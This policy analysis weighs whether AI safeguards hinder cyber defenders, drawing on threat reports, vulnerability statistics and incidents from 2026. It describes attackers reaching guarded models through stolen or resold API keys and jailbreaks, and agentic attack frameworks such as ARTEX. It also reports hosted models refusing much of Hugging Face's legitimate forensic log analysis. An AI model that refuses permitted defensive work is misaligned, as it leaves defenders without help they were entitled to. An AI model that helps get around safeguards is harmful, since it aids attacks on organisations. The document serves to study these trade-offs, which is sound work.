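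Suppose defenders fix 1,000 flaws that attackers don't yet know about. Attackers would have found 57 of them within a year at RAND's rate, or 150 to 200 at Herr and colleagues' rate. The other patches make no difference to attackers that year, except that publishing a patch can reveal the flaw to them while some systems remain unpatched.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI may be raising the rate at which different people find the same flaw, though it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's ledger listed 2 findings as duplicates in September and about 1,670 in November. VulnCheck calculates that duplicates make up 4.4% of all findings, but nobody has checked most of those findings for duplicates. Duplicates make up 23% of the 7,349 findings in the ledger, slightly above the highest estimate from 2017. VulnCheck concludes that other people found and fixed many of these flaws while Anthropic's reports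 were pending. However, nearly all the duplicates appeared in the ledger within two months, and the label may also cover flaws that Claude found twice.

Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

All of this evidence concerns overlap among people who report the flaws they find. Attackers keep their finds to themselves and may look in different places, so their overlap with defenders could be much lower. But if attackers run similar models on the same popular code, the overlap could be as high or higher, and each week of delay in reporting a confirmed flaw would carry more risk.

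Few of the flaws AI has found so far have been seen in attacks. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, traced 1,061 published vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for vulnerabilities in general. These figures don't show how many attacks AI-assisted discovery prevented, because a flaw that defenders fix before anyone uses it looks the same in the data as one that attackers would never have used.

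### From a patch to a protected system

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* shows that the median time to resolve a flaw in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities rose from 32 to 43 days. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in that catalogue. The 43-day median therefore probably covers only completed fixes, which would mean the typical flaw stayed open longer.

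In the same data, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, more than by any other method. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers think this has more to do with organisations falling behind on patches than with attackers' use of AI. The data end in October 2025, before the release of the models that set off the current dispute, so they can't show what those models changed.

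Verizon's sample also leaves out many of the slowest organisations. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion anonymised records of repairs (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*), and Tenable also contributed data (Tenable, 2026). Both companies sell tools for finding unpatched systems, and organisations that buy such tools probably patch faster than those that don't. The catalogue also lists flaws that administrators have most reason to fix quickly. The patch gap for an ordinary flaw at an ordinary organisation may well be longer than 43 days.

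Murphy and Stone explain that trailing-edge organisations have been slow to patch because, while skilled attackers were scarce, a company could neglect its updates and reasonably expect that nobody would bother to attack it. They argue that AI removes this protection by making each extra attack cheaper, and that companies generally increase security spending only after an attack succeeds. In the UK government survey they cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

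Money and attention would not remove every delay, because defenders have to keep their systems running. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) argues that unreliable AI favours attackers who don't mind collateral damage. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server can move on to another target, but a hospital may lose access to patient records, so it tests each patch and keeps a person in charge. Withers also points out that running the best models on all of an organisation's systems may cost too much, while an attacker can afford to run them on one promising part.

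In its latest guidance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which maintains the catalogue, recommends much faster patching, within as little as three days for the most dangerous flaws.

### When attacks begin

The most widely quoted measure of attackers' speed is the mean time to exploit, from Google and its incident-response firm, Mandiant. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch was released.

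That average could be −7 days even if attackers first used most of the flaws after they were patched. For example, nine flaws first used three days after their patches and a tenth first used 97 days before its patch would give the same mean. The average also includes only flaws that somebody caught attackers using. The other figures in Mandiant (2026) come from the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks, which over-represent skilled intruders and victims who can afford to hire the firm.

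VulnCheck covers a wider range of attacks and publishes the whole distribution. The table uses counts from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and groups flaws by their age when evidence of exploitation first appeared.

| First known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days after publication | 9% | 15% |
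| 32 days to a year after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The median fell from 120 to 80 days, so attackers are exploiting published flaws sooner. The second row has 75 flaws for six months, compared with 80 for all of 2025. This is what one would expect if AI helped attackers turn published flaws into exploits. In 2017 RAND put the average time from finding a vulnerability to having an exploit at about three weeks, and models can now do some of this work without help.

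By contrast, the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell to just below its 2024 level, which *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) put at 23.6%. Of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 within 31 days, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% in six months, while the number of exploited ones grew by 10%. The number of exploited flaws may still catch up, because evidence of an attack often appears long after publication.

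VulnCheck's data also have gaps. Attacks on website software make up a third of the cases, partly because several companies that monitor WordPress plugins report what they see. The publication date is also an imperfect stand-in for the day defenders learn of a flaw, as Garrity acknowledges in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Some flaws appear in a public advisory before they enter the main database, so an attack "before publication" may have come after defenders could have acted.

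CISA's catalogue is smaller and makes attacks look much faster. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of new high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025, and that attackers often used such flaws within days. This comparison leaves out older flaws, which account for much of VulnCheck's total. CISA's catalogue also included only 12 of the 61 flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's deliberately vulnerable servers in the first half of 2026.

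Automation has also given attackers unreliable exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025, a 16.5% increase in coverage. Much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work.

One of the biggest accelerations in Mandiant's data was in how quickly criminals who broke into a network handed it over to a second group, which has little to do with finding or exploiting flaws. The typical time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the criminals increasingly installed the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

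### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, started a public race between defenders patching them and attackers trying to exploit them. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Researchers find bugs that nobody can exploit, and the maintainers leave them unfixed. |
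| Earlier in 2026 | The security firm Calif builds working exploits with AI's help and reports the problem. |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first known attempt at exploitation. |
| 21 October | PHP releases patches after details leak ahead of the planned disclosure. |
| 26 October | Attacks have succeeded against decoy servers, with no reports of mass exploitation. |
| 23 November | News of a related flaw, phpAfterShell, appears. |

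AI helped the defenders first. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that the researchers' audits used OpenAI and Google models. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that the original bugs had seemed harmless until Calif showed how to exploit them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem for two years.

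Defenders lost much of their lead because of the leak. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, reports attempts against both flaws on the day the patches came out, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, says mass activity began shortly after their release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how administrators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked.

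Attackers nevertheless achieved very little that anyone has documented. In late October, Sanabria, a security commentator, knew of no breaches through the flaws and thought none of the public exploits worked. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones but had not released them. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gave a similar account. Whittaker also concluded that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, although the headline of Ferreira's article a few days later said that the exploit "ravages servers".

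In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of known attacks doesn't settle the question, because the alarm led people to patch. The flaw was also hard to exploit, which gave them time, and an easier one might have led to a very different outcome. Some danger remained because a new flaw reopened a similar route for attackers, as *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported.

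In this case, the first attempt may have failed, and the worst-prepared organisations were exposed mainly in the days and weeks after the patch. A dataset on time to exploit could still list the case as −4 days, the same as a successful zero-day attack.

### Proofs that remove a whole class of flaws

Defenders can avoid the race to find and patch a certain kind of flaw if they can show that their software doesn't contain it. On 22 October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic's account of the project, reports that Claude first had to patch bugs in some of the libraries.

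A formal proof covers every input within stated limits, whereas testing can miss the one that breaks a program. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Attackers with better models gain nothing by searching for a flaw that the proof rules out. Until recently, such proofs took too much expert labour for most software. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

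How useful each proof is depends on the property it covers. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. An attacker could still get in through a flaw in the library's logic or through software that misuses the library. Where Claude fixed a bug first, users still have to install the corrected version. But the work doesn't require building an exploit, so developers have little reason to make their safeguards block it.

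### Which delays a less guarded model would remove

Anthropic's search for flaws gives a rough idea of what defenders could gain from a less guarded model, because the company can switch off its safeguards and had a model that most defenders couldn't use. It found suspected flaws so quickly that tens of thousands piled up, but there were still waits for human review, maintainers' attention and patches.

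Safeguards probably hinder defenders most when they are confirming a flaw, because this often involves triggering the flaw or trying to exploit it. With a less guarded model, defenders could settle some disputes over severity, and maintainers could waste less time on harmless bugs. The model would help less when people disagree about whether the project should treat a bug as a security problem at all.

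Patch writing is less likely to cause refusals, although a model may not help with the exploit a maintainer wants for testing a repair. Safeguards hardly affect later stages, where delays come from things like a records company building the patch into its product or a hospital waiting for a quiet night to restart its servers.

In the invented hospital example, confirming the report and writing the patch took 21 of the 110 days before the hospital was safe. If a less guarded model halved that time, the hospital would be safe about ten days sooner, whereas halving the 86-day patch gap would save 43 days. In VulnCheck's data, 61% of the flaws that attackers began using in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a month. Where a patch was available, installing it sooner would have protected the affected systems whichever model the defenders used.

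The balance could be different for flaws that maintainers have set aside as harmless. PHP's maintainers left the bugs alone for two years because nobody could exploit them, and the repair became urgent only once there was a working exploit. Safeguards block exploit writing more firmly than any other work, so a model with fewer safeguards could save defenders far more than ten days on such flaws.

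## What attackers have been seen using

Threat reports from 2025 and 2026 show that many attackers use AI models with safeguards, contrary to an assumption behind the argument that safeguards handicap defenders. Some used guarded commercial models, through their own accounts or with access stolen from paying customers, and got a great deal of help from them. Others used open-weight models, which British officials named in November 2026 as one reason for a rise in AI-assisted attacks. Public accounts of some of the largest cases don't name the model.

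The table sorts seven cases by the attackers' access to AI. The five involving Claude come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The other two come from Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) and The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). A key is a code that lets a customer's software use a hosted model, with the use billed to that customer. ARTEX is a program that lets an AI model plan and carry out an attack.

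| Access to AI | Attackers | What AI contributed | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Russian espionage group | Building malware, phishing, sorting stolen data | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took email from at least eight |
| Claude | Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Searching for new vulnerabilities, scouting networks | Targeted about 50 organisations |
| Claude, partly with stolen keys | Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Finding passwords, breaking in, copying data | Took data on about 200 customers of one software company |
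| Claude, partly with stolen keys | Russian-speaking criminal | Scouting, breaking in | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
| Claude, with stolen keys | French-speaking political activist | Scouting, building exploits, sorting stolen data | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Probably open-weight | Attacker of a healthcare organisation in Argentina | Finding and exploiting a flaw | Found a way in within 90 minutes |
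| Model not named, run through ARTEX | Vapor Panda, a group based in China | Automating parts of the attack | Targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine |

These cases can't show how common each kind of access is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it sees only what people do with its own models.

### Attackers on commercial models

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines a larger group of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders relied on a model with safeguards for at least part of their work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that AI use for phishing fell by 8.6% in this data, and suggests that attackers have moved on to uses that matter more to their operations. Alternatively, attackers may have moved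 this work to a free model, where Anthropic would no longer see it, since writing a convincing email is one of the easiest tasks to move.

Google's reports describe a similar change over a shorter period. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) identified malware in active use that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running. The February 2026 edition described attackers saving time on scouting, deception and malware development, and the May 2026 edition described a move towards "industrial-scale application". Some uses were still modest. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a group linked to Iran used Google's Gemini and other AI to find email addresses, write deceptive messages and translate them into local languages.

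In Anthropic's cases, AI did much more of the work. The Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, used AI to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild any malware they caught. Some of the criminals went from first access to large-scale data theft within hours. People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data and decided how to profit from it. Anthropic also notes that a person directed every step in some of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm.

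The attacks mostly relied on familiar methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but some attackers also used AI to find new flaws. The Chinese-speaking group found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month and confirmed several flaws in a security product in its own laboratory. The French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites. Google has separately identified a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI for a wide-scale attack. Google may have prevented that attack by finding the exploit first.

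Some attackers therefore got help from commercial models despite their safeguards, even with exploits, which developers try hardest to block. All of Anthropic's cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and says safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. That is encouraging, but Fable had been available for less than three months when the period ended, access to Mythos was restricted, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

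### Stolen and resold access

Anthropic says criminals want other people's keys so they can sell them, run attacks at someone else's expense, and make their activity appear to come from the key's owner. Only the last reason has much to do with safeguards, since free computing would be worth stealing even if models never refused anything. The growth of this market is therefore weak evidence that safeguards are driving attackers away from ordinary accounts.

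A stolen key helps an attacker get past identity checks and bans on earlier accounts, but the model's trained refusals and the provider's filters still apply. The main exception would be a key from a customer with vetted access. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

The Russian-speaking criminal in the table tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed each time. This is the clearest case in the report of a restriction stopping an attacker from getting something they wanted. The attacks continued because the criminal had already stolen working keys for ordinary models from an AI vendor and was using them against that vendor and other targets.

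Buyers of resold access may not know which model they are using. One group that Anthropic investigated advertised discounted access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Claude logins to sell to other resellers. An investigator who found one of those customers' receipts could easily attribute an attack to the wrong model.

### Open-weight models and attack software

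Since the summer of 2026, much of the concern has been about programs like ARTEX, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls agentic offensive frameworks. The user sets a goal, and the framework has an AI model divide it into steps, carry them out and choose what to do next, often against many targets at once. Many of these frameworks were originally tools for authorised security testing. The framework and the model are separate, so traces of ARTEX on a victim's network don't necessarily reveal which model the attacker used or whether it had safeguards.

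Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Johnson reports that Loui said the safeguards on older open models, such as DeepSeek's, were easy to overcome. In the Argentine case, the attacker gave the model a target and asked it to find a way in, without specifying what to look for or how.

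Loui's account suggests that the gap of several months between open-weight and closed models may matter little in attacks on poorly maintained systems. Attacks rose in the autumn, shortly after better open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, came out. If older models were already good enough, the new frameworks may have contributed more to the rise than these models did. Attackers adopted one of the frameworks, ARTEX, within weeks of its appearance in July.

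The code-hosting site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies continued to spread. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (about 90%) first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and publicity about the removal may have attracted new users.

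### The rise in autumn 2026

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of vulnerabilities being found.

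Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true. AI-assisted attacks could have risen sharply from a low level without changing the total much, or attackers could have used AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Reports from victims also take time to arrive, so a rise that began in September may not have been visible until November.

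The NCSC attributed attackers' greater speed and persistence, at low cost, to frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API, or application programming interface, connects a customer's software to a hosted model, and the resellers sell this key-based access. The statement supports the view that many attackers can avoid the usual way of getting access to a model with safeguards. It does not give the share of attackers using each alternative, and as explained above, resold access usually still comes with safeguards.

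The NCSC also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks make a lot of noise on a network, which helps defenders spot them, though the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier. This fits the agency's earlier forecast that, in the period to 2027, AI would mostly improve existing methods and most groups would use off-the-shelf models (IT Pro, *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*).

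If the NCSC is right, safeguards on defenders' AI probably had little to do with the autumn rise. Closing a known weakness usually means installing a patch, removing an old password or turning off an unneeded service, and a guarded model can help with all of these. The NCSC's statement therefore strongly supports the view that slow repair matters more than restricted access. However, it covers only the incidents the NCSC has seen, and the zero-days that Google and Anthropic found show that attackers are also using AI to look for new flaws.

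On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. The warning extends a 13 November alert about ARTEX to the whole class of tools, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The FBI says AI automates these attacks from the first scan of a target to the theft of data, although people still direct the campaigns. It did not say how many incidents there had been or name any victims. It also did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

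CISA said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not separate attempts from successful break-ins, and attempts can far outnumber break-ins. In the Vapor Panda campaign, for example, the attackers targeted more than 200 organisations but planted malware at only nine. Microsoft described another ARTEX campaign, by a group aligned with the Chinese state, in which AI agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several of those attacks, the group gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting the victim.

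The broadest figures come from a Reuters survey of 16 security companies, which Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*. The companies said breaches had risen by 30% to 100% since last year and blamed AI for making vulnerabilities easier to find. Some were so busy that they turned victims away. These companies see real break-ins, but they also sell protection against them, and a victim that one firm turns away may appear in another's figures. The cause of the breaches is also harder to observe than their number. Not all security companies agreed that the industry was struggling to keep up.

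Recorded attacks can increase because detection has improved. Suppose attackers use AI in 200 attacks every month, and investigators recognise a quarter of these in August but three-quarters in November, after agencies publish advice on what to look for. The recorded number would triple from 50 to 150 without any change in what attackers did. The FBI's warning included 102 internet addresses connected with the activity, along with signs of ARTEX, so records from before and after such alerts are not directly comparable. Investigators could test for this by searching stored network records from earlier in the year for the same signs.

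Other disruptions may have added to the impression of a wave of attacks. Skinner notes that US officials blamed technical faults for most of the large technology outages that autumn, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident. Johnson reports that the rush to patch flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of the outages.

### Whether bans slow attackers down

When attackers depend on a hosted model, its developer can refuse their requests, close their accounts and share information about them with other companies and the authorities. Attackers might accept these risks because the model is better or easier to use than the alternatives, in which case losing access would hinder them. The Russian-speaking criminal kept trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, which suggests that some attackers will put considerable effort into getting better models.

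It is much harder to tell how long a ban delays an attacker. Anthropic's cyber case studies describe the accounts it banned and the safeguards it improved, but not what the attackers did next. Several attackers had ways to continue. The French-speaking activist compared findings from different AI models, and the Chinese-speaking group kept its own collection of finished exploits, which a ban does not remove.

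In one case reported by Google, a Chinese group known as TEMP.Hex used Gemini and other AI tools to research people, including targets in Pakistan. Google disabled the assets associated with this activity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, the group's campaign included similar targets in Pakistan shortly after the research, though Google saw no attacks that resulted directly from that research. Google's action evidently did not prevent the wider campaign, but it may have made it slower or less precise.

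Refusals can also change what people do without stopping them. One documented example is an influence operation in the Central African Republic, rather than a cyberattack. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The refusal blocked the most dangerous part of the operation, but the rest continued.

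The faster a provider bans stolen keys, the more it raises attackers' costs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a banned attacker needs one day to get a new key and can do nothing in the meantime. One of the stolen keys in Anthropic's ShinyHunters case lasted about three weeks. If every key lasted that long, the attacker would lose one day in 22, and each productive day would cost about 5% more. If the provider caught each key after a week, the increase would be about 14%. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a 14% increase roughly offsets a 12% loss of defenders' discovery, provided that all attackers depend on the guarded AI model.

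If half of the attackers use open-weight models that work equally well, bans don't affect them, and the provider would have to catch each of the others' keys after about three and a half days to achieve the same result. Bans could be slower if new keys are expensive or hard to find, but might need to be faster if attackers keep several in reserve, as the activist did. Even very fast bans would often come too late to prevent a break-in that takes two or three hours. They would be more useful against long campaigns and continuous searches for new vulnerabilities.

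To measure the delay, AI developers and security firms would have to follow the same groups after a ban and record when they resumed, with which model, and whether they attacked fewer targets. No developer can do this alone, because it cannot tell from its own records whether a banned attacker has given up, moved to a competitor's model or started running an open-weight one.

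## Two cases from 2026: a blocked investigation and a withdrawn model

Two events in the summer of 2026 did more than any statistics to spread the view that safeguards handicap defenders. In June, an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from every customer, including defenders. In July, Hugging Face tried to investigate a break-in, and hosted models refused much of the work.

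### The investigation at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced cyber refusals entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew where the attack came from. The disclosure describes how AI helped the defenders at two points.

The first was detection. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warning signs from routine noise in its security data, and several of these signs together revealed the intrusion. Responders then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the intruder had done. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and distinguish real damage from decoys.

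The responders began with leading models hosted by commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's later technical report, which Forlini quotes, they "refused a large part of that work". The models presumably did the rest. Fable's rerouting to an older Opus model evidently didn't solve the problem, either because Opus refused too or because Hugging Face's software wasn't set up for rerouting.

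The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours when it would usually take days. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, which summarises a panel discussion, gives an estimate of about a day for work that once took three or four days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company.

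### What the refusals cost

Hugging Face has not said how long it spent on the blocked requests and the switch to GLM-5.2, but the dates put a rough limit on that time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The intrusion begins. |
| 12 or 13 July | Hugging Face probably detects it. |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure, which describes the log analysis. |
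| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learns that it already has. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

The detection date is inferred from the disclosure, which came out on a Thursday and reported that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If the inference is right, the refusals, the change of model, about a day of analysis and much of the repair work all happened within four or five days. The refusals therefore can't have delayed the responders by more than three or four days, and probably delayed them by much less. If the delay was less than two days, the responders still finished sooner than they would have by hand, though later than they would have without the refusals.

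The refusals probably did not delay containment much. The intrusion ended within about a day of its probable detection, and the agents analysed the full log, which suggests that they did much of their work after the intrusion had ended. OpenAI (2026) says that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun containment before the two companies' teams connected. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered through its 20 July request to revoke credentials that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

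Some of Hugging Face's methods also depend less on a detailed reconstruction. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists replacing credentials in bulk among the steps that worked, and a team can do that before it knows exactly which ones an intruder took. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, wrote for the SANS Institute that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because scattered code from OpenAI's test looked just like real malware. A smaller company that couldn't afford to rebuild so much might have had to wait for the analysis, and a refusal would then have left the intruder inside for longer.

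### Vetted access and the developers' response

Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's account mentions any application for vetted access before the attack. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme afterwards and encouraged other defenders to apply. Anthropic, which had a similar scheme called the Cyber Verification Program, didn't immediately comment when Reuters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

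The case is therefore a poor test of vetted access, because Hugging Face appears not to have had any at the time. It shows that a large and technically expert company could be in the middle of an emergency without having arranged vetted access. Lee advises testing an open-weight model in advance because "an exception process is not a fallback". DeGrazia, a forensics instructor who teaches a course on local models, makes the same recommendation in *When Frontier Models Say No*, but also advises against using only local models.

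Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis with a hosted model under vetted access. Hugging Face still has the log, so it or a developer could give the same 17,000 events to the default and vetted versions of a current model and count how many each processes. That would show whether vetting, or the more precise safeguards that Anthropic introduced in the autumn, would have solved the problem.

### What people concluded from it

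Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says that the switch to GLM-5.2 "delayed their response", but gives no source or length for the delay. Failed requests take time, so they almost certainly delayed the analysis somewhat. The dates give little support to the stronger claim that the response as a whole was delayed.

Hugging Face wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. But Reuters quoted its chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also reports his point that a responder can't risk having an account flagged in the middle of an incident. A refusal rate would not capture this problem, since a suspended account stops all of a team's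 work at once. Hugging Face's business is built around open models, so Delangue also has a commercial reason to recommend them.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, concluded more broadly that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do easily. His argument is fairly persuasive for log analysis, where a model mostly explains something that has already happened, but less so for exploit writing, where GLM-5.2 scored well below the best closed models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that developers should control who gets which abilities instead of removing safeguards or refusing everyone.

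The case is also an unusual example of an unrestricted attacker. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it didn't know whether the intruder was using an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards defeated. The models turned out to be OpenAI's own, including an unreleased prototype, running without the filters that OpenAI applies to its products. No criminal could have rented them, so although the defenders did face an attacker with fewer limits than they had, the incident can't show how well a criminal with GLM-5.2 would have done. Ciaran Martin, who directs SANS's network of security leaders, warned the panel against extrapolating from circumstances that should rarely recur.

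### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the more permissive Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered it to block access to both models for foreign nationals, wherever they were. According to SC Media, Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by blocking everyone. The order was aimed at foreigners, but American defenders also lost access because of how Anthropic carried it out.

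The government cited national security. Its reported concern was a jailbreak (a way to get a model to do something its safeguards are supposed to block) that Amazon researchers had found. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally took the findings to two cabinet secretaries and the national cyber director, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that the administration was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

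Amazon's findings concerned Fable's ability to write proofs of concept, people familiar with them told Axios. Proofs of concept show that a vulnerability is real but can also give attackers a starting point for an exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the findings, said they involved prompts meant to support defensive work and did not amount to mass exploitation. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the flaws it revealed were minor and already public.

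Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to make them narrow or hard to find. Findings from other developers' models support the first claim. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in models from xAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If a single narrow jailbreak were enough to justify withdrawing a model, few models could stay on the market, and developers who feared a withdrawal would have a strong reason to block more defensive work. Moussouris said that any fix for the problem Amazon had found would make the model less useful to defenders.

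### The open letter

On 14 June a group of security leaders published an open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the company Corridor, organised it. More than 40 people had signed it by that evening and nearly 150 within days, including senior security staff at Zoom, Adobe and Sophos.

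The letter argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". According to Defense One (2026) and SC Media, it also recommended that the government base its rules on scientific evidence with advice from industry and academia, make them through a democratic process, enforce them openly with time for companies to fix problems, and restrict models no more than public safety requires. Someone could accept all of these recommendations and still think that Fable 5 was dangerous.

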